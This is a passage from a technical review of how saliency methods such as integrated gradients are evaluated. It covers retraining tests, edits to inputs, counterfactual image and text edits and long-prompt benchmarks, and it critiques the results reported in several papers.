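IG also did poorly in later tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels that IG ranked highest were removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) points out that IG satisfies axioms such as completeness but still does poorly at highlighting the pixels that contribute most. The axioms don't guarantee that IG will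 do well in retraining tests, but people who use it to find important pixels might reasonably have expected it to.

### The retrained network is a different network

One objection to ROAR is that the saliency scores describe the original network, while the accuracy figures describe another. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the original network may not have used those pixels, or other pixels may contain the same information.

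Hooker and colleagues demonstrate how far a retrained model can differ from the original. They made a dataset with 16 features that all contained a shared noise term, but only four contained the signal that determined the label. They then removed the 12 signal-free features first, following the worst possible ranking. A linear model's accuracy dropped quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone. They count this steady accuracy as a success for ROAR.

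But the original model does use the signal-free features. They reveal the shared noise, which the model can then subtract from the other four. If $a_i$ is the strength of the signal in feature $i$ and $d_i$ the strength of the noise, the best linear weights are proportional to

$$a_i - c\,d_i, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_j a_j d_j}{\sum_j d_j^2 + 0.01}.$$

A signal-free feature has $a_i = 0$, so its weight is proportional to $-c\,d_i$, which is almost never zero. Removing the feature therefore harms the original model. The retrained model recovers because it can infer the noise from the four remaining features. ROAR correctly identifies which features carry information about the label, but it gives the wrong answer about which ones the original model relies on.

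ROAR also favours saliency maps that highlight one solid region over maps that highlight scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half the area of bird photographs without using any information about the network. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they removed scattered pixels and 28.2% when they removed a single rectangle. Removing scattered pixels does less harm because a network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, which it can't do when a rectangle covers a whole part of the bird, such as its head.

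Blurring a saliency map can improve its ROAR result because it gathers the high scores into patches. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, even though it uses only the map and so can't add information about the network. Song and colleagues also give a simple example. Suppose the label is the first of two coin flips, and an accurate map highlights whichever flip a particular model relies on. A map that always highlights the first flip does better on ROAR, even though it contains no information about the model.

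The bias towards patches helps explain why IG's speckled maps do worse than Grad-CAM's smooth ones. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* supports this, because one of its own methods matched Grad-CAM after its maps were smoothed. However, the bias can't explain why IG only tied with random pixels, since those are scattered too.

### Training the model to expect gaps

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject part of the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that, for one trained model, the output clearly changed because the features were replaced. Asking what would have happened if the edited input had been familiar means asking about a model trained differently.

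They still object to strange inputs, for another reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from data, but on inputs unlike its training data, a model's output depends heavily on accidents such as the random numbers that set its initial weights. Suppose a classifier is trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing any word with a mask token gives the same input, the mask alone, which the classifier has never seen, so the training data doesn't determine its output. Removing a word that scored 0.95 has an effect of 0.05 if the classifier happens to output 0.9 for the mask, but 0.85 if it happens to output 0.1.

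To compare replacements, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two text classification tasks. They removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and measured accuracy, taking a smaller drop to mean that the input was less strange. Mask tokens did well, as did blocking the model's attention to the removed positions. Accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with vectors of zeros than with mask tokens, and up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention.

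Averaging over plausible replacements gave the lowest accuracy, often by more than 10 points, which is surprising because the method uses natural text. The replacements may have lowered accuracy by changing what the text meant rather than by making it stranger. If the second model fills a gap in a glowing review with "dull", for example, the classifier should become less positive. Accuracy is a fairer measure for comparing replacements that add no content.

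Their remedy is to train the model on edited inputs too. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens, chosen at random, and has the original label. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. It raised accuracy on edited texts by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement methods almost disappeared.

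The training also changed how well saliency seemed to work. The researchers removed the tokens each method selected and measured how many percentage points of confidence the model lost, averaged over removals of 5% to 50% of the text. They compared IG with random search, which tries removing random sets of tokens and keeps the set whose removal lowers confidence most. Each method could use about 1,000 passes through the model.

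| Dataset | IG, ordinary model | Random search, ordinary model | IG, model trained on gaps | Random search, model trained on gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.0 | 87.4 | 43.2 | 84.6 |
| BoolQ | 16.8 | 55.8 | 12.2 | 31.6 |
| Evidence Inference | 26.5 | 42.8 | 20.9 | 26.5 |
| FEVER | 17.8 | 32.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| MultiRC | 15.5 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 22.2 |

Random search beat IG on every dataset, which supports Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to query the model directly. But its lead shrank on all five datasets once the models had trained on gaps, by about half or more on all except SNLI. This is probably because a search can find mangled texts that change an ordinary model's output for no good reason, and a model trained on mangled texts has fewer such weaknesses. The only method that consistently beat random search was Hase and colleagues' local search, which starts from several random sets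 of tokens and improves each by small changes.

This remedy has an advantage over ROAR because the model being explained is the one that does the task. However, it works only for people who can train the model. Someone who wants to explain a model already in use would have to replace it first. Hase and colleagues also say they can't guarantee that the training removes all influence of the random starting weights.

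### When a realistic edit misleads

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh chose natural-looking edits to avoid strange inputs, and generative models have made such edits easy to produce. But an edit can look natural and still fail to test what the analyst intended.

The shape of the removed area can reveal the label. Suppose a saliency method picks out exactly the pixels of a heron, and an editor paints reeds over them. If the join is even faintly visible, it still outlines a long-necked bird. A network retrained on such images can learn to recognise the outlines, so its accuracy stays high and the map scores worse for being precise. Rong and colleagues (2022) raised this problem for tests like ROAR. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the gap from neighbouring pixels so that its outline is harder to detect. ROAD is still biased towards patches, though: Song and colleagues found that blurring the map improved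 its ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons. The random gaps that Hase and colleagues use in training avoid the outline problem because their shape is unrelated to the label.

Another problem is that an editor trying to flip an answer can add new evidence as well as removing the old. In the film review that Ross and colleagues edited, "7/10" became "4/10" and the classifier switched to negative. The high rating may have been holding the answer up, or the low rating may have pushed it down. A third version with no rating would separate the two:

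$$f(x) - f(x_{\text{new}}) = \underbrace{f(x) - f(x_{\text{none}})}_{\text{loss of the old evidence}} + \underbrace{f(x_{\text{none}}) - f(x_{\text{new}})}_{\text{arrival of the new}}.$$

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.95 probability of being positive with "7/10", 0.85 with no rating and 0.20 with "4/10". Replacing "7/10" with "4/10" lowers the probability by 0.75, but only 0.10 of that comes from losing the high rating. A saliency score for "7/10" can't be expected to predict the other 0.65, which depends on a rating that wasn't in the original review. A version without the feature isn't always easy to make. Many reviews have no rating, so deleting one leaves an ordinary review, but a photograph of a face with no mouth would be stranger than one of a face smiling or frowning.

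Driving scenes have the same difficulty. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) uses an image editor to replace a grey car at a junction with a red bicycle held upright by a person. If a driving model then advises the driver to wait, the person in the road may be the reason, so the edit shows little about how much the car mattered.

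### Checking the edit before trusting the result

Ding and colleagues test vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. They ask a model to explain its answer, edit something in the image that the explanation cites, and ask again. One model recognised a tennis racket and cited its strings. It gave the same answer, and still cited the strings, after an edit replaced them with a solid surface. The method tests a written explanation instead of a saliency map, but it has the same problem of making a clean edit.

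A program checks that each edit stayed on the target object by finding the object's outline and comparing the original and edited images pixel by pixel. It accepts the edit if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline and fewer than 30% of those outside have changed. If the edit fails, the editor gets one more try. This standard is loose, because an accepted edit can alter more than a quarter of the background.

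Two people also judged 128 of the edits. The program agreed with one of them on 115 and with the other on 122, while the two people agreed with each other on 111. These figures overstate how well the program judges edits. The first person accepted at least 100 of the edits and the second at least 112, so a program that accepted every edit would have agreed with them nearly as often.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) uses stricter filters. An editor removes one object from a photograph, and a program rejects the result if more than 20% of all pixels have changed or if fewer than half of the changed pixels belong to the object. In one dataset 35.5% of the edits passed, and in the other 41.1%. Some edits that passed were still faulty. In an audit of 141 examples, the edit and its description were correct in 87.9%. Three people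 separately checked 60 image pairs, and 93.3% of their judgements were that the right object had gone, while 86.1% were that the question still made sense.

The most useful check in that work controls for the editing process. The researchers gave the same editor 500 of the photographs, told it to change nothing, and measured how much one model's answer probabilities changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different).

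| How the model answered | Edit | Average shift | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, then explanation | Nothing removed | 0.035 | 3.6% |
| Answer first, then explanation | Object removed | 0.096 | 9.4% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | Nothing removed | 0.079 | 8.0% |
| Reasoning first, then answer | Object removed | 0.138 | 13.8% |

The paper correctly concludes that editing artefacts alone don't explain the effects of removing objects, but the artefacts' effect is substantial. Redrawing a photograph with nothing removed produced 36% of the full shift when the model answered first and 57% when it reasoned first. Without this control, an analyst would have attributed the full shift to the objects. The researchers ran the control on only one of eight models and one of two datasets, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

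Copying the untouched parts of the original image back into the edited one prevents much of this damage. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, do this for X-rays in which the editor has to add or remove a sign of disease. Their system generates the original and the edited image side by side. At each step, a learned gate decides which parts of the edited version may differ. At the end, a mask $A$ combines the original $x$ with the generated image $y$:

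$$x_{\text{edited}} = (1 - A)\,x + A\,y.$$

Where $A$ is zero, the original pixels stay exactly the same. The system made an unrelated change in 0.8% of 2,400 requests, compared with 7% to 9% for three earlier editors. By the study's own criteria, 93.5% of its edits made the requested change without unrelated changes or visible faults. A version with the final copying but no gate reached 91.8%, so the copying seems to provide most of the benefit. Two readers who didn't know which system had made each image judged 240 requests and gave similar figures, 93.3% and 91.7%.

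Afaq and Raza warn that copying pixels outside the mask doesn't show that the mask is in the right place, and that an editor can score well with an automatic evaluator without making a medically sensible change. The second warning matters for their own editor because they trained it against such an evaluator. If the evaluator relies on the same misleading feature as the classifier that a researcher wants to explain, the editor may learn to change that feature, and the edits will then seem to confirm that the classifier recognises the disease.

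### What else should change along with the feature

Keeping everything else fixed is harder when the feature is a concept, such as a job applicant's education. Someone with less education would probably have had different jobs too. Editing only the degree tests the effect of the degree itself, while changing the career to match also includes the effect of the degree's consequences.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built datasets using causal models that determine in advance what an edit should change. They wrote one model for each of three kinds of text: personal statements by job applicants, forum posts about symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. Each model sets a concept's value from the concepts that influence it, plus random noise. GPT-4o then writes a text from those values, a template and a few facts about the author. To make an edited version,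 the researchers change one concept, update the concepts it affects, and have GPT-4o rewrite the text, keeping the noise, template and facts unchanged.

They used these pairs to test ways of estimating how much a concept affects a classifier. One was to have another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, rewrite a text with the concept changed. Another, called matching, was to find an existing text that had the concept's new value and was otherwise similar. The best matching method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for rewriting. Matching correctly identified which of two changes had the larger effect 74% of the time, and rewriting did so 49% of the time, which is about chance.

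But rewriting had beaten matching on an older dataset of restaurant reviews, where people wrote the edited versions. Toker and colleagues suggest that people and language models both change as few words as possible, so the rewrites resembled the human versions. In the new datasets, the correct edit depends on a causal model that Gemini wasn't given. Its rewrites therefore measured the effect of a different edit, and their poor result doesn't mean that they were unnatural or gave the wrong effect for the words they changed.

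The reference texts also have faults. Human checkers found the intended concept values in 94.2% of cases overall but in only 84.7% for the job applicants' statements. The researchers adapted one causal model from an earlier study of nurses and drew on real-world statistics for the other two, but they don't intend any of them to match the world's true causal structure. That is acceptable for comparing methods on artificial data, but an analyst working with real applications would have to justify every link in the model.

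### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn these worries into a definition. They call a set of scores faithful, for a given family of edits, if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of the edits within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell - \widehat{\Delta \ell}| \le \xi,$$

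where $\Delta \ell$ is the measured change in the output's logit and $\widehat{\Delta \ell}$ is the change that the scores imply. Validity requires the edits to be of a kind that the model met in training. The definition improves on a general demand for faithfulness because an analyst has to name the edits and the acceptable error before claiming success.

Critics argue that gradient methods fail on agreement because a gradient measures the effect of tiny input changes, while people care about large ones. They also argue that perturbation methods, which replace features and rerun the model, fail on validity because inputs containing zeros or random tokens fall outside the training distribution.

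The criticism applies to common practice, but not to every use of either approach. The explanation about slopes fits plain gradients better than IG. IG scores agree with the effect of the edit when the edited input is the baseline, as in the swap of "France" for "Italy". That swap also produces an ordinary sentence, so the edited input is probably valid. Madsen and colleagues themselves write that such methods can succeed in principle, but that standard training doesn't guarantee it.

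They try to supply one with Steerling-8B, a language model trained from the start to fill in masked tokens. Its training data therefore included masks, much as Hase and colleagues' included gaps, though they added the gaps when training models for a particular task. A token's score is the drop in the output's logit when a mask replaces that token.

When a single token is masked, the score and the edit effect then agree automatically, because they are the same quantity. They may disagree when several tokens are masked together, because the effects of masking each token alone needn't add up to the joint effect if the tokens interact, as with $\min(x_1, x_2)$.

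## Do high scores predict which edits change the output?

Experiments give conflicting results on whether integrated gradients (IG) scores predict which edits change the output. In earlier work, IG did no better than choosing pixels at random in the retraining test ROAR, and it was close to guessing when Bilodeau and colleagues made small changes to single features. But ROAR measures a retrained network rather than the original, and small changes suit plain gradients better than IG. More recent studies edit the inputs of language models and vision-language models directly. IG does no better than chance in some and is clearly useful in others. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers computed IG and what they replaced the original input with. Several of the researchers were also proposing a rival method.

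### Rewriting words until the answer flips

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh proposed a test and had no saliency method of their own to promote. They compared six saliency methods on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small language model. One was fine-tuned for each task, and the other was an off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) and of whole reviews (IMDB), and to sort news stories into four topics (AG-News).

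As in MiCE, a second language model, called the editor, fills gaps in the text. For each test sentence, a program masks the top-scoring 10% of tokens, has the editor fill them to fit the runner-up label, and runs Gemma on the result. If the answer doesn't flip, the program masks 20%, then 30%, up to 50%. A sentence whose answer never flips counts as 50%. If a saliency method gives high scores to the words that drive Gemma's answer, the editor should be able to flip it with fewer changes.

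These are the results for the fine-tuned model on 200 SST-2 sentences, with the smallest of three editors:

| How the program chose tokens | Average share masked | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 56.5% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 40.5% | 32.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% |
| At random | 44.6% | 22.5% |
| IG | 45.7% | 18.5% |

Gradient norm is the size of a token's gradient. Erasure sets one token's embedding to zero and measures the change in the output. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by running the model on randomly masked copies of the text.

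The average share of tokens masked mostly reflects how often the answer flipped, because the editor had to mask a similar share with each method in the sentences that flipped (about 26% with gradient norm, 27% with IG and 26% with random choice). The flip rates are therefore easier to interpret. IG flipped 98 fewer sentences than gradient norm, which is too large a difference to be due to chance. It also flipped 8 fewer than random choice, but that difference could be due to chance.

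The pattern was similar on whole film reviews, where gradient norm needed 29.1% of the tokens, IG 43.3% and random choice 43.8%. On news topics, every method was within two points of random.

IG may have done badly because of how the researchers computed it. They used a baseline of zeros and only five steps, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed 20 to 300. They also combined the scores for the two labels in an unusual way. Instead of simply subtracting the runner-up's scores from the chosen label's, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh first divided each set of scores by its overall length:

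$$S = \frac{\mathrm{IG}_{\text{chosen}}}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}_{\text{chosen}} \rVert} - \frac{\mathrm{IG}_{\text{runner-up}}}{\lVert \mathrm{IG}_{\text{runner-up}} \rVert}.$$

Suppose two tokens score 6 and 8 for "positive" and 3 and 4 for "negative". Subtracting the second set from the first gives 3 and 4. But if each set is first divided by its Euclidean length (10 and 5), both become 0.6 and 0.8, so subtracting gives zero for both tokens and loses the information about which matters more. The researchers did the same with KernelSHAP, and it was the only other method that did no better than random on these sentences.

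The result for erasure also suggests that the computation was at fault. Erasure did almost as well as gradient norm, even though it compares a word with a zero embedding, as IG does with a baseline of zeros. So the comparison with zero can't be the whole problem. Unlike erasure, IG moves every embedding away from zero at once, so its scores partly depend on how the model handles nearly empty inputs. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the other two.

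Gradient norm also has an advantage in this kind of test because it gives high scores to positions where the output responds strongly to change. These positions help an editor that can write anything in the gaps, whether or not the original word contributed much.

The results for the instruction-tuned model were less clear. On SST-2, erasure needed 40.8% of the tokens, gradient norm 41.4%, IG 44.7% and random choice 44.8%. On whole reviews, IG flipped more answers than random choice with all three editors. With the largest editor, IG flipped 61.0%, random choice 55.5% and gradient norm 44.0%. No method consistently beat random choice on news topics. A developer therefore can't assume that the best method for a fine-tuned model is also the best for an off-the-shelf one.

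Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how strange the edited texts were to the model. They counted a text as off-distribution if Gemma found it less likely than 99% of ordinary sentences from the same dataset. With tokens chosen by gradient norm on SST-2, the instruction-tuned model gave these rates:

| Replacement | Off-distribution texts |
|---|---|
| Smallest editor | 1.4% |
| Largest editor | 8.3% |
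| Deletion | 19.9% |
| Blocked attention | 80.9% |
| Mask token | 94.8% |
| Token for an unknown word | 97.5% |

For this model, the three editors gave similar rankings of the saliency methods, while the rankings from the other replacements agreed much less. A poor result for a saliency method may therefore come from a poor choice of edit. However, all three editors learned from the same kind of examples, so they may share biases.

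For the fine-tuned model, the rate was near zero with every replacement. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh take this to mean that fine-tuning makes the model more resilient to damaged text. Fine-tuning may instead have made the model poor at estimating how likely a text is. With mask tokens, the rate was 0.0%, even though the cut-off is defined so that about 1% of ordinary sentences exceed it.

### X-rays with a verified region

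In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, first using edits to find regions that a model's answer depended on and then checking whether saliency methods highlighted them.

They started with 6,170 questions about chest X-rays from three public datasets. Each question asks whether the image shows a particular finding, such as a collapsed lung, and experts had drawn boxes around the evidence. An image editor called RadEdit then helped to filter the questions for each model:

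1. The model has to answer the original question correctly.
2. RadEdit repaints the boxed area without the finding, and the model has to change its answer.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the boxes, using two different instructions, and the model has to keep its answer both times.

The researchers ran this filter on six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, which answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 3,940 samples, of which 1,880 have direct answers and 2,060 include reasoning.

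Only about 5% of the combinations of question, model and answering style passed the whole filter. The share ranged from 1.4% to 20.3% across models and datasets. Many cases failed even though the model's answer was correct. When answering directly, Gemma3-4B got 85% of the questions from one dataset right, but only 3% of the questions passed. Experts had marked every finding the questions ask about, so the correct answer is always yes, and a model could do well by saying yes without using the boxed area. The filter rightly removes such cases, but it also removes cases where the evidence, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, lies partly outside the boxes. The results therefore apply to a small, unusually clear set of cases.

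Xiong and colleagues compared their method, MedFocus, with 11 existing ones. Their main measure was overlap, the area shared by the highlighted region and the experts' boxes divided by the total area the two cover. They turned each heat map into boxes by keeping the top 10% of pixels with nonzero scores and drawing boxes around the connected patches. In a further test, they used 144 other questions to choose a separate threshold for each method and model. Precision in the table is the share of the highlighted area that falls inside the experts' boxes.

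| Method | Overlap, fixed threshold | Overlap, tuned threshold | Precision, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 13.2% | 26.4% | 37.1% |
| Attention from one head | 14.0% | 25.3% | 35.3% |
| Occlusion | 20.4% | 25.8% | 44.9% |
| MedFocus | 37.9% | no threshold needed | 45.4% |

Occlusion blacks out one small patch of the image at a time and measures the change in the output. IG used 36 steps, with a baseline of either black or the average pixel value, whichever did better on the 144 questions.

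Changing the threshold doubled IG's overlap from 13.2% to 26.4%, so the lower figure reflects the conversion into boxes as much as IG itself. But 26.4% is still poor. Even after tuning, IG did no better than one of the other methods, which combines gradients with attention and averaged about 26% overlap over the 1,880 samples. The area that method highlighted almost always contained the experts' boxes entirely, so it must have covered most of the picture.

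IG's precision was 37.1%, which is better than chance. The experts' boxes cover at most about 26% of the average image, so pixels chosen at random would have a precision of no more than about 26%. Precision is arguably a fairer measure here than overlap. The edits show that the answer depends on something inside the boxes, but the model may use only a small part of that area. A heat map that highlighted exactly that part would have high precision and low overlap.

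MedFocus doesn't use gradients. It locates 11 parts of the anatomy, such as each lung and the outline of the heart, then blanks a box around each one and reruns the model. It also tests four pairs, such as both lungs together. The effect of blanking region $c$ is

$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid x_c)\big),$$

where $y_t$ is a token of the original response, $x$ is the original X-ray and $x_c$ is the blanked one. Both probabilities also depend on the question and the earlier tokens of the response. MedFocus returns the box with the largest effect, or the whole image if no effect is large enough.

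MedFocus's success supports the view of Bilodeau and colleagues that people should query the model directly. It took 1.65 seconds per sample, compared with 7.60 for IG. But the overlap comparison favours MedFocus because its list of body parts comes from ImaGenome, one of the three datasets that supplied the experts' boxes. On ImaGenome, its overlap was 54.3%, compared with 22.2% for occlusion. On VinDR-CXR, where the boxes are much smaller, its overlap was 14.9%, compared with 13.6% for occlusion. Occlusion also blanks parts of the image and reruns the model, so much of MedFocus's lead over it probably comes from knowing in advance which shapes to test.

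The researchers also tried MedFocus with realistic edits. When RadEdit painted healthy tissue into each box, overlap fell from 37.9% to 32.3%. The drop is surprising because the benchmark's samples had been selected using RadEdit's edits, which should have favoured RadEdit. On a smaller set of samples, blanking scored 45.6%, painting in healthy tissue 41.1%, and painting in a different disease 32.2%.

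To check that the effect didn't come simply from damaging the image, the MedFocus study also blanked a box of the same size elsewhere. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the selected region blanked and 0.57 with the other box blanked, so the location mattered. Blanking could still favour large regions over small ones, which would help on this benchmark because the boxes often cover a lung. MedFocus selected the left lung, alone or with other regions, in 75% of the direct-answer samples from ImaGenome.

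This result is consistent with the evidence that strange inputs distort edit effects. A method chooses the right region as long as the largest effect is there, so blanking can succeed even if it exaggerates every effect. An analyst who wants to know how much a region contributed also needs the size of the effect to be accurate, and the overlap scores don't test accuracy of size.

### A password hidden in irrelevant text

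Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested saliency on long prompts in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (NeurIPS 2025). They hid a made-up password in unrelated text and asked a language model to state it. In one prompt, a sentence giving "Yin" as the password to an invented place was surrounded by an essay about a trip to an island.

They first checked that the model answered correctly, then scored every token for its influence on the answer. Their measure, the hit ratio, is the share of the total score that goes to the system prompt, the sentence with the password and the final question. They assumed that the rest of the text had no influence, so a perfect method would have a hit ratio of 100%.

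The researchers were promoting a rival method, Attention Bias Optimization (ABO). It adds an adjustable number $\alpha_i$ to the attention that the model pays to token $i$, and searches for values that minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \alpha) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i).$$

The first term rewards making the answer $y$ more likely. The second term discourages giving extra attention to many tokens, with $\sigma$ squeezing each value into the range from 0 to 1. The final values of $\alpha_i$ are the scores.

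They did not test IG. They tested the gradient multiplied by the input and cited the original IG paper for it, but that method uses only the gradient at the input, not gradients along a path.

The first two columns of figures below are hit ratios for the model Mistral-7B. AT2, which learns how to weight the model's attention, did best of the existing methods at 10,000 tokens. The last two columns, calculated from the hit ratios, compare the average score of a relevant token with that of an irrelevant one.

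| Method | Hit ratio, 1,000 tokens | Hit ratio, 10,000 tokens | Relevant vs irrelevant, 1,000 tokens | Relevant vs irrelevant, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 7.2% | 0.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient norm | 10.2% | 1.2% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 13.6% | 1.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| AT2 | 20.4% | 5.6% | 3.3 | 8.2 |
| ABO | 45.3% | 15.4% | 11 | 25 |

Hit ratios fall steeply on long prompts, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that existing methods break down there. But the ratios would fall even if the methods were improving. At 10,000 tokens, irrelevant tokens outnumber relevant ones by about 138 to 1, so very small scores on each irrelevant token add up to most of the total. The average relevant token stood out more in the longer prompt, and the same was true of every method on the other model they tested at 10,000 tokens. On Llama-2, tested up to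 4,000 tokens, some methods did get worse by this measure, including both gradient methods.

The assumption that the surrounding text has no influence is also doubtful. It implies that replacing that text would leave the probability of "Yin" unchanged, which a correct answer to the original prompt doesn't establish. A model's attention weights add up to one, so each extra token can take some attention away from the password. The extra text also changes the password's position, which can matter. When the researchers put three conflicting passwords in one prompt, the model's output consistently favored the first. Some of the scores they count as errors may therefore reflect small but real effects.

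Their pruning experiment gives better evidence, because it changes the input. They deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long passages and measured how often a model still answered multiple-choice questions correctly. Here are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Method | Half of the tokens deleted | 90% deleted | 95% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all tokens | 45.5% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Gradient norm | 79.6% | 41.0% | 10.1% |
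| Gradient multiplied by input | 79.3% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| AT2 | 81.2% | 56.0% | 36.2% |
| ABO | 81.7% | 65.1% | 51.2% |

The gradient methods looked little better than equal scores in the password test, but they did much better here. They were almost as good as ABO with half the text gone, and ABO's advantage appeared only when very little text remained. A low hit ratio therefore doesn't mean a method is bad at choosing which tokens to keep.

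The researchers also edited the highest-scoring words to change what a model wrote. Replacing toxic triggers with spaces lowered the average toxicity score from 0.53 to 0.24 with ABO, 0.28 with AT2 and 0.41 with TokenSHAP, a Shapley method. In another test, they replaced the top-scoring word of a neutral prompt with "negative". The share of negative responses rose from 53.6% to 89.7% with ABO, 69.3% with AT2 and 80.2% with TokenSHAP. AT2 therefore had a larger effect than TokenSHAP in the first test but a smaller one in the second. The reported comparisons don't include edits to a randomly chosen word. This matters especially in the second test, because adding "negative" anywhere in a short prompt might make the response more negative.

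### Tests in which IG does better

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) also proposed a rival method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, but IG beat random choice and the other gradient methods in their tests. They edited text by replacing tokens' embeddings with zeros. In one test, they removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In the other, they kept only those tokens and measured how much of the probability remained. They repeated both tests with different numbers of tokens, averaged the results of each, and subtracted the first average from the second. A high result means the chosen tokens were close to both necessary and sufficient.

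These are the totals for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Completing facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| IG | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Average attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

IG outperformed random choice by the widest margin on questions about a passage, where the answer usually depends on a few words. IG did worse than the rival method on every task, and also worse than a simple average of the model's attention weights.

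This nearly reverses the results for the fine-tuned Gemma model, where gradient norm did best and IG did no better than random choice. The models, tasks and edits all differ. Setting an embedding to zero is a large change, which a slope at the original input may predict badly. IG is computed over that same change when its baseline is all zeros, as is usual for text. An editor that writes new words makes a different change, so IG's success with zeros doesn't show that it would predict the effects of natural rewrites. Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge that zeros may produce off-distribution inputs.

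IG had mixed results in a study by Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*. Their own method, DMDINTEL, treats a model's internal states as a sequence that evolves from token to token, and scores each token by its part in the main patterns of change. They compared it with IG and with principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the main patterns without regard to order. The edit replaced the top-scoring tokens with spaces, and the researchers measured the fall in accuracy. For hateful posts from the dataset HateXplain, the falls were as follows:

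| Fine-tuned model | IG | PCA | DMDINTEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.7% | 56.9% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 47.8% | 44.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 51.2% | 44.5% |

IG beat DMDINTEL, the researchers' own method, on Llama and Qwen but came last on Mistral. The paper states that DMDINTEL consistently ranks first or second, but the table shows it last on both Llama and Qwen. On product reviews, IG did best for negative reviews with Qwen and Mistral, and worst for positive reviews with all three models. None of these comparisons includes random tokens as a control.

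The study's main test compared the scores with GPT-4.1's lists of important words. For hateful posts, DMDINTEL found 64% of the listed words with both Llama and Qwen, and IG found 60%. Yet on both models, blanking the words IG chose reduced accuracy more than blanking DMDINTEL's. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, matching such a list measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* provides the most direct comparison of IG scores with measured effects. It used IG to study how a user's suggestion influences a model's reasoning, and it proposed no rival method. The researchers gave two models, Gemma-4-E4B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, descriptions of real disputes and asked whether the writer was in the wrong. Some prompts also included the user's opinion that the writer was.

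For each pair of prompts, the researchers kept the response fixed and compared the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. They then trained a small network to modify the model's internal state at every token position so that the model would respond to one prompt as if it had received the other. Let $\ell(z)$ be the difference that remains after applying the modifications $z$. Starting from a baseline with no modifications, IG used 16 steps to divide the total improvement, $\ell(0) - \ell(z)$, among the individual modifications.

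In each response, the researchers took the five modifications with the largest scores and five chosen at random, and measured the effect of removing each one on its own. They then calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the effects, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | IG score and effect | Size of modification and effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.58 | 0.36 |
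| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.53 |

These are medians over many responses. IG predicted the effects better than size alone did, but the test suits IG because removing a modification returns that position to IG's baseline, which is the change IG scores. The score and the measured effect can still differ because IG changes all the modifications together, while the test removes only one. The choice of modifications may also raise the correlation. If IG separates the top five from five random ones, the correlation can be high even if IG orders the top five badly.

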